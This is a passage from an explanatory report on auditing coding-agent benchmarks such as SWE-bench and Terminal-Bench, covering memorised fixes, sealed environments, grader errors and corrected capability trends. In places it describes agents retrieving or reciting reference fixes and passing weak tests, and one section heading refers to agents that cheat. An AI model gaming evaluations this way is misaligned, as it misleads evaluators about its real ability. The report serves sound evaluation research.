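A score can stay too high even after an auditor closes every run-time leak, because the model may have memorised the fix during training. Most of the fixes in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro were online before developers trained the current models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their sealed version of SWE-Bench Pro does not stop an agent from reproducing a memorised fix.

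django-11099 is an example. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's ID, wrote out the reference fix for both username patterns, including the line numbers. An agent running that model could produce the same two lines in a container with no network and no later history.

### What each explanation predicts

An agent that passes may have retrieved the fix, remembered it or worked it out. An auditor can try to tell these apart by changing the conditions and measuring how the score changes.

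| Change | If the agent retrieves fixes | If it remembers them | If it works them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the known leaks | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Use tasks newer than the training data | Stays the same if the fixes are within reach | Falls | Stays the same if the tasks are equally hard |
| Reword the issue text | Hardly changes | May fall, if the wording prompts the memory | Stays the same |
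| Use a private repository with unpublished fixes | Falls, unless a copy is in the container | Falls | Stays the same if the tasks are equally hard |

CAISI points out that an agent can find an answer during the run even when the benchmark is newer than the model. A private repository prevents both retrieval and memorisation, so an auditor can't tell from a lower score there which one the agent had been using.

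### Models that recite fixes

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter, its placement "around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

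This is good evidence that memory caused a pass, because an agent is unlikely to guess the name. The model may have learned the name from Django's release notes rather than from the fix, but either way it used information from after the date of the task. If memory explained all 31 passes, it would account for 6.2 points of the score on those tasks. Memory could also have helped on easier tasks, where its effect is harder to see.

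OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the reference fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to vary its prompts, and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. One judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the answer. All three models reproduced reference fixes or exact task details for some tasks. OpenAI did not publish how many, so the experiment shows that contamination exists but not how much it raised any score.

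The published examples also vary in strength. For astropy-13236, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that the reference fix deletes. Those lines are in the repository the agent receives, so the model could have learned them from an old copy of Astropy without seeing the fix.

For django-11451, GPT-5.2 recalled the two lines that the reference fix adds, which stop a login attempt early if the username or password is missing. But it put them before the code that looks for a username under another name. On a website that identifies users by email address, code that passed the address as `email` instead of `username` would then fail to log them in. An agent that remembered the lines would still have to work out where to put them.

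In django-11099, by contrast, the agent hardly needs to have memorised the fix, because Grosse's issue report already contains a working pattern. A model that can recite the fix could probably also write it from the report, so reciting it doesn't show that the model passed because it remembered the fix.

OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference fix word for word.

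### Naming the file without seeing the code

Other researchers have tested memory by withholding the repository. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the issue text and the project's name, and asked which file needed to change. The model that did best on SWE-bench Verified had these results:

| Tasks | Named a correct file | Same, leaving out issues that mention paths or imports |
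|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Later issues from three SWE-bench projects | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from pandas and PyTorch | 52% | 46% |

No model exceeded 53% on pandas and PyTorch, two popular Python projects outside SWE-bench. Part of the drop from SWE-bench may be legitimate, because a model can learn a project's layout without learning any particular fix, just as a programmer who knows Django well can often guess which file handles usernames. Later issues from the SWE-bench projects are a better comparison, and the best model's accuracy still fell by 17 points on those.

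Even the 17-point gap is only a rough measure of memorisation. The later issues are newer than SWE-bench, but some may still be in the models' training data, which would make the gap too small. OpenAI's reviewers had also screened the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which would make those tasks easier and the gap too large.

Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that each fix changes and asked eight of the models to recreate them. They measured the share of five-token sequences (tokens are words or pieces of code) that matched the repaired version. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 35.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.3% on the later issues. For OpenAI's o3-mini, it was only 3.6% on Verified, although the model had named a correct file for 68% of the tasks. The two tests can therefore give very different estimates of how contaminated a model is.

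Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2026), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, used a stricter measure, which required the model to name every file that the fix edits. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for 65% of Verified tasks but only 12% of tasks from September 2025. The newer tasks came from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a project that keeps collecting recent issues from GitHub. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar gap, which depended heavily on the measure:

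| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All files, from the issue text | At least one file, from the issue text | At least one file, with a list of the repository's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 63.2% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109 tasks) | 19.3% | 38.5% | 81.7% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50 tasks) | 8.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |

The newer fixes seem to edit more files, which makes it harder to name them all. When the model had to name only one file and could see the file list, the gap between Verified and the January tasks almost disappeared. Much of what the models remembered was therefore information that an agent in a normal run could get with one command, so the large gaps in the tests without a file list probably overstate how much memory raises a score.

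### Rewording the issue and disguising the repository

Measuring complete agent runs avoids this problem. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changed how SWE-bench Verified tasks looked while keeping the bugs and tests the same. When a language model reworded the issue text, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored exactly the same as before, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost 2.0 points. Rewording alone is therefore a poor test for memory, because the agent still sees the familiar repository and may recognise the bug from the code.

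The researchers next renamed the project's files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere, with software translating the agent's commands back to the real names. Renaming alone lowered the three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Combining this with reordering definitions and rewriting code near the bug lowered them by 6.0 to 11.2 points. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks chosen because they showed the strongest signs of contamination.

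A misleading name makes code harder to follow even for someone who has never seen the project. To check whether this explained the losses, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini:

| GPT-5.4-mini | Original repository | Disguised repository |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| New tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% |

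Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder and that agents rely on familiar code. The number of actions supports this, since it rose by 76% on the old tasks and only 8% on the new ones. But the 17.3% score on the new tasks represents only 19 passes. If the disguise had removed the same share of passes there as on the old tasks, the agent would have lost four or five, and chance could easily hide a change that small.

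The experiment also can't distinguish knowing a project from knowing a fix. On django-11999, the agent took 37 actions without the disguise and 217 with it, but submitted the same patch. It no longer knew where things were, but it could still repair the bug. Auditors who use this method should also seal the environment, because disguising a name makes a fix harder to look up on the web.

### Old tasks against new ones

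Agents usually score much higher on old tasks than on new ones when the two are compared directly. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) ran the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same set-up on both. It solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but less than half that share of the newer tasks. Unfamiliar projects explain little of the gap. Even on newer tasks from SWE-bench's own projects, the best agent solved only 22.96%, compared with 18.89% on newer tasks from other projects.

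The remaining explanations are memory of particular tasks or a difference in difficulty. *ChainSWE* (2026) compared success rates by how old each issue was when the model was released. Success averaged 46.7% on issues less than a year old and 65.9% on those more than four years old, and the benchmark's other two set-ups showed nearly the same rise. Older fixes have had more time to spread through training data, but older bugs may also be simpler.

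*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published research findings, did control for difficulty. Among tasks of similar difficulty, agents had no consistent advantage on findings published before the model's training data ended. The comparison covers only 40 tasks of a different kind, so it is weak evidence about bug fixing, but it shows how a score gap between old and new tasks can mislead if it isn't adjusted for difficulty.

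Having a test's answers in its training data does not necessarily raise a model's score. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model's training data included most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test about scientific charts. Anthropic altered 100 of the questions to change the answers while keeping the difficulty about the same. Mythos Preview and two rival models scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals.

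### Patches that resemble the reference fix

An auditor can also look for signs of memorisation in the submitted patches. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how closely agents' security patches matched the developers' own fixes, ignoring comments and the text of messages. On average, 25% of the patches were extremely similar to the developers' fixes. In one example, the agent added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value.

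But many programmers would add that check, because a short fix leaves little room for variation. The models produced more of these near-copies when run as complete agents than when given only a little surrounding code. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall the fix, but it could equally help the model find the one place where a simple check works. A useful control would be the rate of near-copies on equally short fixes that are too new for the model to have seen.

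A patch's resemblance to the original fix is stronger evidence of copying when the fix is long. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents' passing patches on refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, did not closely resemble the originals. This makes word-for-word copying from memory unlikely, but an agent could still remember the idea of a fix and write its own version.

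Anthropic used resemblance to screen three SWE-bench benchmarks for memorised patches. A model judged how likely each patch was to have come from memory, and was told to disregard any overlap that a competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task that the judge flagged for any of the compared models, which was 8–15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview had led Claude Opus 4.6 by between 9.5 and 24.4 points, and removing these tasks reduced its lead by at most 3.5 points. This suggests that memorised fixes do not explain most of the lead, but it does not show how much memory raised either model's score.

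For example, in one flagged run, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, and only at the end seemed to recall the reference fix, down to the helper functions. It might well have passed with the solution it had already built.

### A two-by-two design

To estimate retrieval and memory separately, an auditor can run one agent on old and new tasks, each in an open and a sealed environment. Suppose the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

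| | Open | Sealed | Loss from sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, in the training data | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| New tasks, after the training data | 68% | 54% | 14 points |
| Gap between old and new | 12 points | 18 points | |

The drop in score after sealing estimates how much retrieval added, provided that the seal is complete and removes no legitimate help. The score drops by 8 points on the old tasks and 14 on the new ones. The drop may be smaller on the old tasks because the agent has memorised some of the fixes that it can no longer look up. If so, the old tasks understate how much the leak would help an agent that had not memorised them. The new tasks show a drop only if their fixes are already public and the agent could access them before sealing.

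The effect of memory has to be estimated from the sealed column, where the gap between old and new tasks is 18 points. The gap is smaller in the open column because agents can look up new fixes that they don't remember, so comparing old and new tasks without sealing them would underestimate the effect of memory.

The 18 points measure memory only if the two sets of tasks are equally hard. One way to check is to run another model whose training data ended before either set existed. Suppose it scores 40% on the old tasks and 34% on the new ones, both sealed. It can't remember any of the fixes, so its 6-point gap reflects difficulty. Subtracting this leaves 12 points for memory:

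(72 − 54) − (40 − 34) = 12.

The subtraction assumes that the harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. They may instead reduce both models' passes by the same percentage. The older model lost 15% of its passes, and the same loss would take the first agent from 72% to about 61%. It scored 54%, which is 7 points lower, so the estimate for memory drops from 12 points to 7. We can't tell from the scores alone which assumption is right, and the choice matters more when the two models differ greatly in ability.

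*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found this problem in real data. Grouping models by whether their training data ended before a benchmark's release did not isolate the effect of contamination, and most benchmarks had no unexposed model for comparison. The paper found a stable effect only for a benchmark released midway through the range of training cutoff dates, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. SWE-bench's tasks were public by 2023, so any model too old to have seen them would be far weaker than today's agents.

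Chance also affects the comparison between old and new tasks. With 500 old tasks and 100 new ones, the 95% interval for the 18-point gap extends roughly 10 points either side. Much of this uncertainty comes from which new tasks happened to be in the set, so more runs help less than they do when an auditor compares open and sealed runs of the same tasks. The SWE-rebench samples in the studies above had between 50 and 110 tasks.

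The auditor also needs a reliable date after which material counts as new. *Harness or Model?* (2026) set this date 30 days after the latest documented training cutoff among its models, 31 January 2026. Asking the models for their cutoffs would not have worked, because DeepSeek's model produced three different dates. According to the paper, a similarly named Gemini model had a later cutoff, so an unnoticed substitution would have invalidated the control. Documented cutoffs can't rule out exposure through channels that the developer did not list.

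Unpublished tasks avoid the question of dates. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 100 unpublished changes to real projects, written by engineers. The agents worked offline with later history hidden, which corresponds to the cell for new tasks in a sealed environment. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%. The gap between that and a SWE-bench score would not measure memory, because the researchers gave partial credit and selected tasks that were difficult for current models.

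The benchmark could provide a better comparison later. Vrdoljak and colleagues tested seven models on all 100 tasks before releasing 24 and keeping 76 private. Future models may train on the 24 but should not see the 76. If they improve on the seven models' scores by more on the public tasks than on the private ones, memorisation would be a likely cause, since the same group of engineers wrote both sets. With only 24 public tasks, each worth about 4 points, the effect would have to be large to be detectable.

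## Weighing undeserved passes against undeserved failures

The audits described so far mostly lower an agent's score, because they look for passes that the agent did not earn. Correcting undeserved failures raises the score, so an auditor who has measured only one kind of error can't tell whether the original score is too high or too low, or by how much.

### The net correction

Let *s* be the reported score, *u* the share of passes that are wrong, and *w* the share of failures that are undeserved. Removing the wrong passes and restoring the undeserved failures gives

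corrected score = *s* − *s*·*u* + (1 − *s*)·*w*.

Suppose that a tenth of the passes are wrong and a tenth of the failures are undeserved:

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 30% | 80% |
| Wrong passes removed | −3 points | −8 points |
| Undeserved failures restored | +7 points | +2 points |
| Corrected score | 34% | 74% |

With the same error rates, the weak agent's score is 4 points too low and the strong agent's is 6 points too high. The strong agent has more passes that could be wrong and fewer failures to offset them. The errors cancel only when *s* = *w* / (*u* + *w*), which is 50% in this example.

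*w* will probably change as agents improve. Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject every correct solution. An agent that can solve 30% of these tasks and 30% of the rest will score 27%, and only 3 of its 73 failures (4%) will be undeserved. An agent that can solve 90% of each will score 81%, and 9 of its 19 failures (47%) will be undeserved, because it rarely fails for any other reason. An auditor therefore has to measure both error rates again for each new agent.

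The formula corrects only grading mistakes. A retrieved pass is a correct solution, so the auditor has to measure its effect on the score with a sealed re-run. If no agent could have completed a task, for example because a website has closed, the auditor should leave it out of the total instead of counting it as a success, because the agent produced no correct work.

### Evidence that scores are too low

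OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly because it thought the original benchmark understated what models could do. In 2024 it reported that GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold scored 33.2% on the new version. Agentless had previously scored 16% on the original. Some of the gain may have come from easier tasks rather than fairer ones.

The screening missed many unfair tests. In OpenAI's February 2026 audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). About 49 of those had tests that required a particular implementation, and about 26 had tests for behaviour that the description never mentioned. In sympy-18199, for example, the original pull request fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The task describes only one of them, but the hidden tests check all three, so an agent that fixes only the described problem will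 fail.

In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. A researcher working with agents that could run the tests judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. It did not review the other 445 tasks this closely, so some of them may also be broken.

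Agents can pass some broken tasks. Only about 70% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are sound, but the best launch score was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if that model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the researcher judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Only about 30 of those 56 passes, or 69 of the 105, can be due to weak tests. The model must therefore have passed some tasks whose flaws should have made them harder to pass.

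An agent that passes an unfair test may have guessed what the test required, or it may have retrieved or remembered the reference fix. Copying the fix also copies any function name or unstated behaviour that the test requires, whereas an agent that works from the description has to guess these details. Unfair tests therefore give copying an extra advantage. Sealing the environment removes that advantage, but the remaining score may understate what the agent can do, because the agent still has to guess.

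Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives more direct evidence because its maintainers repaired the tasks and ran agents on them again. They fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine tasks depended on outside software or services that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight did not allow enough computing resources for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. For example, the instructions for one specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

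Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained the most, at 12.1 points. If its results on the other 61 tasks stayed the same, its pass rate on the repaired tasks rose by about 38 points. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the two versions and also found gains of up to 12 points.

Some of those gains depend on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Buchanan and colleagues found that changing the scaffold could lower an OpenAI model's score on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, and that more time per task closed the gap. An agent that runs out of time deserves to fail if speed is part of the test, but if the benchmark is only meant to measure whether the agent can do the work, too short a time limit makes its score too low.

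### What each audit could find

OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. A task whose tests accept almost anything would rarely have been in that group, because o3 would have passed it. The audit could therefore find many unfair tests but few weak ones, and its 59.4% figure is poor evidence about the 362 tasks that OpenAI left out.

Audits of failed runs are even more clearly one-sided. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people checked 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

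| Finding | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The grader rejected correct work | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task was broken | 7 | 4.7% |
| The evidence was unclear | 5 | 3.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader failed it. One OSWorld task asked for the computer's battery level, although the virtual machine had no battery. Only the 16 runs with correct work, such as the WebArena one, belong in *w*. The rate varied by benchmark, from none of WorkArena's 24 runs to 5 of WebArena's 23. Dong and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their sample how many passes were wrong.

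Developers often notice a faulty grader only because a good agent fails. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on rebuilding old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. They found some defects by looking for cases where several independently written programs agreed with each other but not with the expected answer. This works well for exposing wrong expected answers, but it won't reveal a test that all the programs pass by mistake.

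The choice of test cases can also bias an audit in the other direction, toward finding undeserved passes and missing undeserved failures. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) checked official graders with submissions they built themselves. For SWE-bench Verified, they used the reference fix, an empty patch, and the reference fix minus one of the lines it adds. If the incomplete fix passes, the tests may be too weak. But the only full solution is the reference fix, which the benchmark's builders made sure would pass, so the check can't show whether the tests would reject a different correct solution.

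Yao and colleagues audited only passes and refuted 34.4% of them, so their corrections could only lower scores. Undeserved failures would cancel this effect if there were as many of them as refuted passes. On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack refuted 61 passes and another 195 runs had failed, so the original score would be right if 61 of those failures (31%) were undeserved. On SWE-Bench Pro, it would take 219 of 711 failures, also 31%.

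The evidence on whether *w* is that high is mixed. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is unusual because it examined both passes and failures on SWE-bench Verified. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the original projects to review agents' patches. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). With so few issues, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, which is still well below 31%.

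Newer agents may have a higher rate of undeserved failures, however. METR's patches came from models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the 31% applies to GPT-5.6-sol, which passed 80.5% of its runs. A stronger agent's failures are more likely to be on tasks like the 138 in OpenAI's audit, more than half of which had tests that could reject correct work. We can't tell from these studies whether GPT-5.6-sol's score was too high or too low.

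METR's results for passing patches can't be used to estimate *u* either. The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of these patches, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. But they refused some for poor style, and they rejected about a third of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged.

### Counting defects in SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues reviewed the whole public set of SWE-Bench Pro before releasing V2, and repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. They counted each task once, under its main defect, so the table can be split by the direction in which the defect would push a score:

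| Defect | Tasks | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 141 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct work fails |
| The grading setup or container decides the result | 247 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | The task is easier to pass |
| Tests are too weak | 34 | Incomplete work passes |
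| Other | 21 | No clear direction |

By this count, 403 tasks had defects that could cause correct work to fail, and only 56 had defects that made a pass easier. In one of the 403, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to keep each name exactly as the system returned it, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". In one of the 56, the agent had to add a cache, which stores data that a program will need again. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a version that never stored anything could pass.

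The seven-to-one ratio is a poor guide to the errors in actual scores. For 223 of the 403 tasks, Dan and colleagues changed only the grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. The old setup sometimes ran out of time or memory, but a correct patch could pass when it didn't. Excluding these tasks leaves 180 against 56, or about three to one.

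The review may also have missed many weak tests. One of its two audits started with failed runs, and the other compared the instructions, tests and reference fix without running anything. TestJack refuted 219 passes on the same 731 tasks. Yao and colleagues ran each task twice, so those passes must come from at least 110 different tasks, more than three times the 34 in the table. Some of the 110 may be in other rows, because the table lists a task with two defects only once, and TestJack may have been too strict.

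A single defect can cause both undeserved failures and undeserved passes. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. One function should return true when a value is not in a list. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the hidden test expects false because the original project had a bug that its developers fixed later. The test therefore fails an agent that writes the function correctly and passes one that reproduces the bug.

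### Defects that change no grades

An auditor can't convert a count of defective tasks into score points without checking the runs. An agent may fail a defective task because it can't do the work, or pass because it happens to do what the test expects. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Before the repair, every agent setup they tried had failed 18 of these tasks, but each of the other nine was passed by at least one setup.

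Other defects clearly did change grades. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, every correct patch had to edit a settings file that the hidden tests also changed. The old grader could not apply the tests to the edited file, so it failed the patch. Across the benchmark, such conflicts caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 combined to fail. The repaired grader removed all of these conflicts.

Leaving out defective tasks doesn't reliably measure their effect either. Epoch AI excludes 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that do not run properly on its computers. Leaving them out would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. By contrast, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing flawed tasks found by an agent raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench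 2.

The second result does not estimate undeserved failures, because removing tasks that agents usually fail raises the average even if every failure was deserved, and flawed tasks may also be hard. The flaws seem to be real, since human reviewers confirmed 23 of 25 sampled major flaws on SWE-bench Verified. An auditor has to repair the tasks and grade the agents again to measure how much the flaws lowered scores, as the Terminal-Bench maintainers did.

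### Errors that cancel only on average

Suppose two agents each pass 60 of 100 tasks. The first has eight undeserved passes and two undeserved failures, so its corrected score is 54%. The second has two undeserved passes and eight undeserved failures, so its corrected score is 66%. The average of the two scores is 60% before and after correction, but the corrected scores differ by 12 points.

Defects distort rankings less when they affect every agent in the same way. On Terminal-Bench, the order of the 19 agents hardly changed after the repairs, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). That correlation would still allow 12 of the agents to move two places each, which could matter to a buyer choosing between the top two, though it might not matter to someone studying general progress.

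Errors can also cancel within one agent's total, as they nearly did with WebJudge, and still leave individual tasks wrongly graded. A safety team that wants to know whether the agent can carry out a particular attack needs a correct grade for that task, which a correct average doesn't guarantee.

Repairing only one kind of error can make a benchmark score less accurate. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, with 10 undeserved passes and 10 undeserved failures. If the maintainers repair only the tests that reject correct work, its score rises to 70%, although its true score is 60%. This could be a problem for SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks and fails only four. Even if all four failures were undeserved, they would add 0.6 points, so an undeserved-pass rate of 1% would make the score too high. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with weak tests, but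 the TestJack results suggest that more such tasks may remain.

### What a net figure would require

To estimate the net error in an agent's score, an auditor needs random samples of both its passes and its failures. Reviewers should judge each submission against the task description without knowing how the grader marked it, and apply the same standard to both groups. They should record broken tasks separately. Error rates differ between agents, so correcting a ranking requires such samples for every agent in it.

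The samples also have to be large. Suppose an agent scores 80%, and reviewers find 10 wrong passes in a sample of 100 passes and 30 undeserved failures in a sample of 100 failures. The corrected score is 80 − 8 + 6 = 78%, with a 95% interval of about 5 points either side, so the auditor can't tell whether the original score was too high or too low. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take more than 1,200 labels. Most of them should go to passes, because each pass in this sample represents four times as many runs as each failure.

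Benchmarks would also have to keep failed submissions, not just the passing runs that Terminal-Bench's leaderboard requires, so that auditors can measure how much correct work the graders rejected.

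## Redrawing capability trends after an audit

Forecasters usually care more about how fast scores are rising than about any single score. An audit that lowers every score may leave the measured rate of progress unchanged or remove most of it, depending on whether the error grew from one model to the next.

### When an error changes the slope

Let *b*₁ be the number of points by which a benchmark overstates an older model's score, and *b*₂ the same for a newer model. Then

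reported rise = true rise + (*b*₂ − *b*₁).

Suppose the true scores are 50% and 60%:

| Overstatement, older model | Overstatement, newer model | Reported scores | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 60% to 70% | 10 points |
| 2 points | 12 points | 52% to 72% | 20 points |
| 12 points | 2 points | 62% to 62% | None |

A constant overstatement cancels out, a growing one makes progress look faster, and a shrinking one can hide it altogether.

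An audit leaves the rise in scores between two models unchanged only if both scores were overstated by the same number of points. If a fifth of each model's passes are unearned, reported scores of 50% and 75% become 40% and 60%, and the rise shrinks from 25 points to 20. The newer model's score is still 1.5 times the older one's, so a forecaster who works with ratios would see no change.

### Claude models on SWE-bench Multilingual

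Jain also reports standard and sealed scores on SWE-bench Multilingual. With each model at its maximum effort setting, the overstatement grew with every release:

| Model | Standard score | Sealed score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 points |
| Rise from 4.6 to 4.8 | 14.8 points | 6.0 points | |

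Only 40% of the reported rise remains after sealing. Opus 4.8 appears to fail nearly two thirds less often than Opus 4.6 on the standard scores, but a quarter less often on the sealed scores.

The size of the correction also depends on the effort setting. At "high" effort, the rise between the same two models is 7.0 points in the standard harness and 4.0 in the sealed one, so 58% of the rise remains. Moving Opus 4.8 from high to maximum effort added 8.1 points in the standard harness but 2.8 in the sealed one. Much of the apparent benefit of more reasoning therefore came from finding existing fixes more often.

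The GPT models had smaller gaps, from 1.1 to 3.8 points, and the gaps did not grow between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At the "xhigh" setting, GPT-5.5 scored 1.2 points lower than GPT-5.4 in the standard harness and 0.8 points lower in the sealed one. OpenAI's trend in these runs was flat in both harnesses.

Sealing changed the ranking more than the GPT results alone would suggest. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from 15th place to 8th, while Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 9th to last.

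The Claude calculation depends heavily on the tiny gap for Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Pro, another team found that the same model lost 6.9 points when they removed later history, whereas Cursor found a loss of less than one point. If Opus 4.6 had a gap of 6.9 points on Multilingual in another scaffold, and Opus 4.8 kept its gap of 9.1, the overstatement would have grown by about 2 points instead of 9. Chance is less likely to explain Cursor's result. Even if each of the four scores came from a single run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the growth in the gap would be 8.9 points, give or take about 6.

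### Patches that maintainers would merge

A trend can also depend on what counts as success. METR tested this with the four maintainers who reviewed agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and together they covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from agents.

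The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted 68% of them, which METR used as the baseline. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would also reject patches that failed the tests.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points lower than the scores from the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

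The evidence on the rate of progress is much weaker:

| Analysis | How much slower progress was by the maintainers' verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 9.6 points a year | 5.5 |
| Without the adjustment for human fixes | 15.5 points a year | 4.6 |
| Only models that led at their release | 4.1 points a year | 12.1 |
| Sphinx | 21.4 points a year | 7.6 |
| pytest | 23.7 points a year | 10.5 |
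| scikit-learn | −12.1 points a year (faster) | 10.0 |

The main result has a 95% interval from about −1 to 20 points a year, so METR calls it only weak evidence that progress is slower. The adjustment, which divides by 68%, makes the maintainers' curve almost 50% steeper.

Accepted patches can rise more slowly than passing patches even if later passing patches are just as likely to be acceptable. The maintainers reviewed 30 passing patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they had accepted half of each group, accepted patches would have risen by about 16 while passing patches rose by 33, so the slope would have halved.

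Some of the disagreement is about which kind of progress to count. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them but still having poor code quality. That raised the test score but hardly changed what maintainers would merge. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

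METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results cannot be used to correct the scores of models released in 2026.

### Time horizons when agents cheat

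METR is better known for measuring progress by a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Task length is how long the task takes a person, not the agent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages their successful times, and for the rest it uses estimates. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

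P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *t* is the task's length for a person and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

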